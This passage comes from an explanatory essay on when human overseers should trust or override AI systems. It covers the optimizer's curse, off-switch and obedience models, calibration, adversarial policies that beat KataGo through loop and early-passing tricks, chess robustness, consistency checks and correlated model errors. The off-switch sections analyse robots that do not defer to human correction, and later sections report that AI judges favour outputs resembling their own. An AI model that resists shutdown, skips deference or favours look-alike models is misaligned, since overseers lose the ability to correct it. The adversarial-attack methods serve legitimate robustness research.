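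They also identify three situations in which a limit can help however much data the algorithm has: it lacks relevant knowledge, it assumes the wrong kind of relationship, or its data contain errors. The petrol station example illustrates the first. Suppose demand equals 100, minus twice the station's own price, plus the competitor's price, and the two prices have always moved together. An algorithm that has only its own station's records will estimate that demand falls by one unit for each unit increase in price, which is half the true effect, and will recommend a price of 50. If the competitor now charges 33, a manager who matches that price will take in about a third more revenue than at 50. The override works because the manager knows the competitor's current price and the algorithm doesn't.

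### The best-looking of many options

Some surprising outputs come from a search, in which a program scores many moves, designs or molecules and presents the one with the highest score. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that the winning score is too high on average, even if the scoring method has no bias towards any option. An option can win because it is good or because the scoring happened to err in its favour, and choosing the highest score selects for both.

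*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner, the option with the highest score, with the option that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, but its true value is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the winner's must average zero or more.

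The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their scores differ only because of independent, normally distributed noise, the highest-scoring of three will look better than it is by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of that noise. For ten options the figure is 1.54, and the formula in Ben-Haim's notes gives about 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give revised figures for three options with equally spaced true values. The average overstatement is 0.54 when the spacing is one standard deviation of the noise, and 0.07 when it is three. Their original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. Shared errors also reduce the effect, since a mistake that raises every score equally does not help any one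 option win.

If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest-scoring option is still the best choice even when its score is overstated, but the overseer should expect it to be worth less than its score indicates. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism".

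This correction can change which option ranks first when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the true values of the options average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. A startling option scores 10 with a noise of 3, and an ordinary option scores 8 with a noise of 1. The overseer should keep a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of each option's lead over the average, where *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and *e* is that of the noise in the option's score. The startling option keeps a tenth of its lead, for a corrected score of 5.5, while the ordinary one keeps half, for a corrected score of 6.5.

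A surprising search result is therefore more suspect when the program has compared many options, when the scores are noisy compared with the real differences, and when the program's own score is the only evidence for the winner. It is more suspect still if the program scores unfamiliar options less accurately than familiar ones. Suppose that 100 options are equally good, but ten are unlike anything in the training data and have scores three times as noisy as the rest. One of those ten will get the highest score about 90% of the time. The search favours unfamiliar options because they have the largest favourable errors. This reason for suspicion disappears if the program can score its options exactly, as when a chess program finds a forced checkmate.

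*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. The model proposed four rewrites at a time, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 separate questions. When the program used 16 test questions to choose, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. In every setting examined, at most 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

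Testing the starting version and the current one on 64 fresh questions removed the bias from the reported gain on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but these did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. Correcting a score is a different problem from making a better choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, similarly concludes that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal.

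### Should a machine defer to an imperfect person?

The calculations so far assume that the overseer can override the system. Two papers led by UC Berkeley researchers examine when a machine built to serve a person would do better to let that person keep the ability to override it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that does not know how valuable an action would be to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. Switching off is worth zero.

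Suppose the robot calculates a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth -50. On average, acting at once is worth 4, while waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 9, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad.

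Real people make mistakes. If the person in this example decides correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 6.2, which is still better than acting at once. Waiting is the better choice as long as the person is right more than about 64% of the time. The person's judgement has to be better when the robot is more confident. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting for the same person is worth only 7.8. The person would have to be right more than 95% of the time for waiting to be better.

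The paper's general result treats the robot's belief about the action's value as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*.

Here *r* measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's true value, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who has information the robot lacks. The second is the value that would be lost if the person pressed the switch at random. Waiting is worthwhile only when the first term is larger, so it is never worthwhile if the person's decisions are unrelated to the action's value. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

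These results depend on assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do given any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality.

A robot with a wrong model may be confident when it should be uncertain. If the robot above is 99% sure but the true chance is 90%, it will act at once and gain 4 on average, when waiting for the person who is right 80% of the time would have gained 6.2. Its calculation is correct given its figures, so it has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, but leave the effects of a wrong model to future work. Making every robot very uncertain would not solve the problem, because an underconfident robot is much less useful.

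*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot uses the orders to infer the person's preferences, then decides whether to obey. The researchers prove that a robot that makes the best use of this evidence will do at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are right. Its eventual advantage over an obedient robot is larger when the person is a worse decision-maker, but takes longer to appear because poor orders reveal less about what the person wants.

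The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the person cared about ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of those features disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that, until models are reliable, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

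They also propose that the robot check for the problem by obeying its first ten orders regardless and counting how many it would have refused if each had been the only order it had seen. With the learning method they used, a robot with a sound model should find almost no orders it would have refused. If it finds many, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

An overseer can count disagreements in a similar way. In the earlier illustration, the overseer and the system disagree in 21% of cases on distribution and 50% off it. If they disagree in seven out of ten similar cases, with independent errors, the likelihood ratio is about 120. That is enough to justify overriding if wrongly overriding and wrongly deferring are equally bad, provided the overseer is still performing well. But an overseer whose own accuracy had fallen to 50%, while the system's stayed at 99%,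 would also disagree with it half the time, and the system would be right in 99% of those disagreements. The overseer can tell from the count that one of them has probably met an unfamiliar kind of case, but not which one.

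## Does the machine's own confidence reveal its errors?

An overseer who can't tell from disagreements with an AI which of them lacks the competence to judge a case might look at the AI's confidence. If its confidence reliably fell in unfamiliar cases, the overseer could override the low-confidence answers and accept the rest.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar cases

Developers test calibration by grouping a system's answers according to stated confidence and checking that the share of right answers in each group matches.

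The result applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the system from the earlier illustration, which is right in 99% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, reports 99% confidence every time.

| | Cases | Stated confidence | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98,000 | 99% | 97,020 | 99% |
| Unfamiliar | 2,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 50% |
| All | 100,000 | 99% | 98,020 | 98% |

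A developer who tested only familiar cases would find perfect calibration. Testing on the full mix would reveal a gap of one percentage point, which most people would consider good enough, even though the gap in the unfamiliar cases is 49 points.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a confidence figure useful, either. A system that reports 80% on every question and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to reject. An overconfident system can be more helpful. If it reports 99% on answers that are right 90% of the time, and 90% on answers that are right 60% of the time, both figures are too high, but they still show which answers most need checking.

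An overseer therefore needs to know whether the system's confidence figure falls when the system is failing, and early enough to act on. The proof by Hein and colleagues covered only extreme inputs, but Go programs have also shown misplaced confidence in legal positions on an ordinary board.

### KataGo's estimate while it was losing

KataGo is an open-source Go program, far stronger than any human player. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with search. It trained by playing against itself, and it learned from the results of those games to predict its chance of winning, called its value estimate.

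Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat KataGo. Each attacker played many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

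The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed when it was behind under the scoring rules in use. In a test of 250 games, KataGo lost 247. After its last move in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. If those estimates had been calibrated, it would have lost only one or two games. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by about 86.

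This result is narrow. The games used rules for computer play, under which stones that people would agree to remove as lost can still deny the opponent territory. KataGo also chose its moves directly from its network, without search, and even a small amount of search defeated the attack.

Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The attacker let KataGo take most of the board while luring it into building a chain of stones that formed a closed loop. It then gradually surrounded the loop and captured all of it. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge whether these loops are safe. The loops are normally very rare.

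Search did not remove this weakness. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games, even though the researchers estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

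In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the loop, which was usually too late to save the game. In a sample of 25 such games, KataGo's last chance to save the win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games lost with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. AlphaGo's estimate had been similarly slow to fall after its mistake in game 4 against Lee.

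The high estimates were partly right. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimate passed 90% before move 10, and the expert agreed that a strong human would have had a large advantage there. KataGo could still have won by a huge margin until move 189. Its estimate described the position reasonably well but predicted the result terribly, because it didn't account for the mistake KataGo would make.

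KataGo's training partly explains this. It was trained to estimate how often it would beat a copy of itself from a given position, and a copy would hardly ever set this trap. An overseer who reads "99%" needs to know what outcome the developers trained the system to predict, and against what kind of opponent.

A value estimate also differs from confidence in a move. A program that is badly behind may report a 10% chance of winning while choosing the best move available, and one that is far ahead may report 99% while making a move that loses the game.

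Neural networks can learn to judge these positions. The attacker that exploited early passing predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. Its network was the same general kind as KataGo's, but it had trained on games in which the trick occurred. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's estimates failed because games with the trick were so unlike the games it had played against itself.

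### A mistake that beginners could see

The team's expert judged that anyone playing at KataGo's usual level would easily find the move that saved the loop, and that someone who had played for a few months or less might find it too. The attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about novice level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

People could also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo built by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used the same plan against several other leading programs.

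A beginner watching one of these games would have been right to override KataGo, a program that could beat the world champion, even though its confidence was a reason not to. The beginner would have needed a specific reason, such as seeing that a large group was surrounded and about to run out of space. Peng and colleagues would let a weaker party correct "obvious" errors of this kind.

It is hard to know when to speak up. A beginner who demanded a defensive move whenever some stones looked threatened would interrupt many good plans, and the experiments did not measure how much that would weaken play. One observation suggests that it may do little harm when a program is far ahead. As the attacker improved against later versions of KataGo, it began to lose more often to an early, weaker one. The early version did not seem to detect the trap, but it made many defensive moves when it was ahead,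 and some of them happened to save the group. If a system reports a 99% chance of success, a safe default that gives up a little of its lead may be worthwhile in case the figure is wrong.

These experiments show that a superhuman program can be confidently wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens. The attackers were searching for failures, whereas enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. An estimate of 99% probably deserves trust in ordinary play, but it deserves much less when someone stands to gain by steering the system into a position it misjudges.

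### More search and more training

An overseer who has time could let the system search for longer and see whether its answer changes. Wang and colleagues tried this on ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win with a search of 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion. A longer search can therefore give useful warning of an error, but it offers only weak reassurance when the answer stays the same.

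Developers can also train a system on the cases it got wrong. From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that began from looped positions. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions. They also trained KataGo for nine rounds against attackers that were retrained after each round.

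| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Retraining helped. The attackers in the table won less often than the original attacker had against the unprotected program, and the program retrained for nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already faced. But new attackers kept finding variations. Most of these would look like the same trick to a person, and they were about equally easy to defend against.

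In the "gift" attack, by contrast, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even received a list of the moves the rule prohibited.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, a vision transformer, and loop attacks still beat the program. They suspect the cause is self-play. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never lose because of a mistake they all make.

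An overseer has reason to be careful with claims that a known failure has been fixed. The fix may work on the examples that exposed the problem while the system remains overconfident in closely related cases.

### Shuffled chess

Unfamiliar situations can also arise without an attacker. In Chess960 (Fischer random chess), the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The other rules are almost the same as in standard chess, but memorised openings are of little use.

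*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues) states that a chess model rated 2750 drops "closer to amateur level" on shuffled positions. It cites *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), but that study does not support the claim as stated.

Ruoss and colleagues trained models of several sizes to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, using 10 million games scored by the chess engine Stockfish. The models play the move with the highest predicted chance, without searching ahead. On the chess site Lichess, the largest model earned a rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. The researchers tested only their smallest model on shuffled chess, where its rating against programs was 1539, compared with 2054 at ordinary chess.

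Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 515 points below an opponent should score only about 5%, so this is a steep fall. The comparison is rough, because the two ratings come from different games and different sets of opponents. It also doesn't show how far the largest model would fall.

A later test gave mixed results. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model the same size as the largest one from the original study. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third at ordinary chess and fifth at shuffled chess. On Lichess, however, its ratings for the two were close, at 1550 for ordinary chess and 1571 for shuffled.

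They suggest this is because Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way whatever the starting position, while people also rely on openings and patterns they have memorised. Shuffling the pieces therefore handicaps the human opponents as well as the model. An overseer could likewise become worse at the same time as the system, and so may notice no drop in its performance relative to their own.

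The model's moves could also look normal when they had become worse. Mészáros and colleagues checked whether each move was legal and whether it matched Stockfish's first choice.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Boards crowded with extra knights and rooks | 90% | 2% |

The last column exaggerates the decline, since several opening moves may be about equally good, and a player with a dozen extra knights probably has many ways to win. But on the crowded boards, the model's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 14% of the time. The model had lost most of its grasp of strategy but still understood most of the rules, so an overseer who checked only that its output was well formed would have accepted nearly all of these moves.

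Neither study reports whether the models became less confident on shuffled boards. The original study does describe three ways in which a model's predicted chance of winning could mislead at ordinary chess:

- The prediction could hit a ceiling. The model sorted chances of winning into 128 equal bands, so everything above about 99.2% looked the same. In overwhelmingly winning positions it sometimes wandered between different plans, and occasionally drew or lost. The researchers' remedy was to consult Stockfish whenever the model rated all of its top five moves above 99%.
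- The model lacked some relevant facts. A chess game can be drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the model saw only the current board. Its predictions could not take this risk into account, so the researchers had to add a separate check.
- The prediction could be unstable. In one game the model strongly favoured a rook capture and rated Black as ahead, while Stockfish preferred White. Chess masters who studied the position thought Stockfish was right. One move later, the model's own evaluation had switched to agree.

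The ceiling is especially awkward for an overseer. Ruoss and colleagues needed outside help in the positions where their model was most confident, and an overseer would be least inclined to check those.

### What low and high confidence are worth

Suppose a system reports low confidence in 5% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 2% of all cases are unfamiliar. A report of low confidence then raises the chance that the current case is unfamiliar from 2% to 14%. A report of high confidence lowers that chance only to 1.3%, because the system also reports high confidence in 60% of unfamiliar cases.

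In the earlier illustration, overriding was the better choice above a 49% chance of being off distribution if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, and above 3.4% if accepting an error was ten times as bad as rejecting an insight. A low confidence figure would therefore justify overriding in the second case but not the first. A high figure would change neither decision, because the overseer would have accepted the answer without it in both cases.

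The system's reported confidence can also be useless. If it is high just as often in unfamiliar cases as in familiar ones, it leaves the overseer's estimate at 2%. KataGo was worse than this hypothetical system in the positions its attackers created, because it stayed confident in nearly all of them until the game was lost.

Low confidence is most useful when the system has learned from enough difficult cases to recognise one. Even when its low confidence is justified, as it was on the 122 questions described earlier, people may be unable to correct its mistakes. Low confidence can be a reason for an overseer to look for a verifier or fall back on a safe default, but it does not show that the overseer's own answer is any better.

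High confidence is informative when the case resembles those on which developers measured the system's calibration, and when the way the case was chosen didn't make an error more likely. Attackers deliberately choose cases that the system is likely to get wrong. A search for the highest-scoring design or molecule can do the same unintentionally, because it favours options that the system has scored too high.

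The overseer may not be able to tell whether a case is familiar to the system, as the earlier cyclone experiment suggested. Developers are better placed to find out, because they can remove one kind of case from the training data and then test the system on it. The cyclone researchers did this with strong storms. Mészáros and colleagues did something similar in chess, removing positions that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens. Both teams measured how well the system performed. Recording its stated confidence in the same test would show whether confidence falls along with accuracy. An overseer could then use the results for withheld and ordinary cases to calculate how much weight to give a low or high confidence figure.

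## Can cross-checking expose a mistake that nobody can judge directly?

An overseer who can't retrain an AI system can still ask it more questions and look for answers that can't all be true. Other AI systems can help by answering the same question or by arguing over the answer in front of a person.

### Contradictions within one system

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general form of a consistency check. The tester finds inputs that satisfy a relation P, chosen so that the true answers must satisfy a relation Q. A person must be able to verify both relations but need not be able to verify the answers. If the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

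Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, the opening round. A team has to survive the group stage to win the cup, so surviving can't be less likely than winning. At least one figure must be wrong, and someone who knows nothing about Argentina's players can see that.

Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. The researchers checked four rules:

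- Rotation and reflection: on a board with no pawns and no castling, direction doesn't matter, so turning or flipping the board should leave the score unchanged.
- Recommended move: the score already assumes best play, so making the move that Leela recommends should barely change it.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the score.
- Swapped sides: giving White's position to Black and Black's to White should swap their prospects exactly.

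Leela usually obeyed the rules, but not always.

| Rule | Positions tested | Score shifted by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

The rates for rotation and reflection are hard to compare with the others because those tests used artificial positions of a type that rarely occurs in master games, and the researchers recorded the largest difference among several versions of each board. The tests of the other three rules used positions from a database of real games. Even there, Leela's score changed by more than 0.5 in roughly 120 positions after its recommended move was played.

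One of the failures came from a master-level game. Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. When Leela evaluated the position after that move, it put the chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A novice who compared the two numbers before Black played the move would have known that something was wrong.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that kept modifying boards to make Leela's scores conflict found up to nine times as many serious conflicts as random sampling did. As with KataGo, deliberate search exposed weaknesses that rarely showed up in ordinary positions.

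### Checking the one answer in dispute

Failure rates over thousands of positions describe a system in general, but an overseer usually has to judge one surprising output. To check it, they need to ask a second question whose answer is logically linked to the first. In chess, they can turn the board or make the recommended move, then ask for a new score. With a forecast, they can ask for the probability that the event will not happen.

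People can test an AI's decision about a person by changing one fact in the file and running it again. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, this way on the records of 1,560 criminal suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. An official could run the same test on a single disputed refusal.

A contradiction of this kind is strong evidence against the disputed score. Turning a pawnless chessboard doesn't make the position harder or easier to judge, so if the two scores conflict, each is equally likely to be wrong. At least one must be wrong, so the disputed score has at least a 50% chance of being wrong. If the scores differ by 0.6, at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more. The AI may still choose the right move even when its score is wrong.

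Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a system can make the same mistake on both questions. AlphaGo's error at move 79 against Lee would probably have passed the recommended-move test, since its estimate of its winning chances did not collapse until move 87. A program that misjudges looped groups in every orientation will also give the same wrong score however the overseer turns the board.

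### Forecasts that don't add up

These checks suit forecasting because nobody can confirm a forecast when it is made. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts often contradicted each other. Newer models still contradict themselves, though some do so far less.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured contradictions in 15 models by treating each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The larger the profit a bettor can guarantee, the worse the contradiction. In one case, a model gave a stock a 40.00% chance of a small fall the next day, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The first two chances add up to only 78.33%, so someone who bought those two bets and sold the combined one would make about 0.03 whatever the stock did.

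This profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their accuracy varied little. More consistent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That correlation helps someone choose between models, but it doesn't establish that any particular forecast is right. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent. They also found that adding irrelevant details to a question could make contradictions ten times larger, so an overseer who words a follow-up question carelessly may cause the contradiction they find.

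Whether a contradiction picks out the individual answers that are wrong is a separate question, and Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested it on seven recent models. Each model estimated a probability directly and then, in separate sessions, estimated the pieces needed to calculate it. Suppose a model puts the chance that a source is careful at 70%, and the chance that its report is true at 80% if it is careful and 40% if it is not. Together these imply that the report is true with probability

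0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%.

If the model's direct answer is 50%, the two conflict. Potash built the questions so that the true probability could be calculated, which let him compare the size of each conflict with that of the error. He measured both in log-odds, a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points and a gap of 0.5 is about 12.

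| Model | Gaps above 0.5, out of 130 | Average error of direct answer, gap of 0.1 or less | Average error of direct answer, gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

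Every model was less accurate where its answers conflicted, with errors between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large. This is partly because two conflicting estimates can't both be close to the truth. The two most consistent models had so few large gaps that their figures in the last column mean little. Even when the gap was small, their answers were off by about 0.25 on average, or around 6 percentage points near 50%. As models become more consistent, this warning appears less often, but some errors remain.

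An overseer also can't tell from a conflict alone which answer to keep. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability calculated from the pieces was closer to the truth in 64% of the cases with large gaps. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. An overseer would need test results for the particular model to know which to prefer.

Asking the same question in different words can help identify the kind of error. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly appeared under some wordings and not others, so averaging several answers should shrink them. More of Gemini's gaps persisted through every rewording, and asking again would not remove those.

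### Why making answers consistent may not make them right

An overseer might try to resolve a contradiction by adjusting the answers. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 60% chance of winning by at least five. The second event can't be more likely than the first, and the smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both at 50%.

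This adjustment reduces the total squared error of the two forecasts whatever happens. If the candidate wins by three points, the total falls from 0.72 to 0.50. In every other case it falls from 0.52 to 0.50. But if the candidate wins by ten points, lowering the forecast of a five-point win from 60% to 50% has made that forecast worse. The adjustment therefore may not improve the answer that the overseer cares about.

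In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to remove contradictions from forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could draw on news reports. The smallest adjustment removed every contradiction they tested for but reduced the average squared error by only 2.8%. A language model with no special training for the task also removed every contradiction, but it increased the error by 4.0%.

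The best results came from a small model trained to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts before revising them. It reduced error by 9.3% and contradictions by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, error fell by only 2.7%. When answers contradict each other, it is therefore more useful to compare the reasoning behind them than to average them.

In earlier work, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found similar results. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction. Those contradictions became smaller, but neither accuracy nor other kinds of consistency reliably improved. They note that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

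Training for accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced its contradictions by 15% overall, measured by the profit a bettor could make from them. But the model's answers to questions and their negations became less consistent, and comparing those answers is one of the easiest checks for an overseer to run.

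### When several systems agree

Comparing a system's answers with those of a different system might expose an error that the first system makes every time, as long as the second doesn't make it too. The comparison is less useful the more often both systems make the same mistake.

If three systems are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.1%. So when all three agree, their answer is right 99.9% of the time.

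Now suppose that all three systems give the same wrong answer on 8% of questions, and that on the rest they make independent errors just often enough to keep each system 90% accurate. They are all right on 86.1% of questions and all wrong on 8.0%, so a unanimous answer is right only 91.5% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the overseer's confidence by 1.5 percentage points instead of almost 10. Four-fifths of each system's errors produce no disagreement, because the other two systems make the same mistake.

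Counting how often two systems agree won't reveal this problem, because accurate systems agree often anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for it. Two systems that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

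If the observed figure is 91%, it is halfway between 82% and 100%, so the models' similarity is 0.5. The researchers refined the measure to use the probabilities that models assign to each option, and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 language models, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes became. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern. They say that switching to a different network design may not solve the problem. This fits the finding that loop attacks still beat KataGo after researchers replaced its network with a transformer.

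The similarity also affects models that grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

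Other measurements support the general finding:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it out.
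- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

With a correlation of 0.77, asking all three models adds little to asking one. If *n* forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation *r*, their average is equivalent to that of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent forecasters. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1.3.

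The forecasting figure probably overstates how much the models share weaknesses. An unforeseeable event makes every forecaster, however good, wrong in the same direction. The results on legal questions don't have this problem, because the answers were already known when the models were tested.

A second system can be more useful to overseers if it works differently from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate. A physics-based weather model can expose an error that several learned models share, as one did for record-breaking heat. Disagreement is worth investigating even when agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. In the example with the trap, if one of the three systems disagrees with the other two, the question probably isn't one that all three get wrong. The majority is then very likely to be right, provided the systems are answering familiar kinds of questions.

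### Letting two systems argue

A second system may be more useful as a critic than as a voter. In a *debate*, two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. It rests on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If so, a judge who could not have found the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

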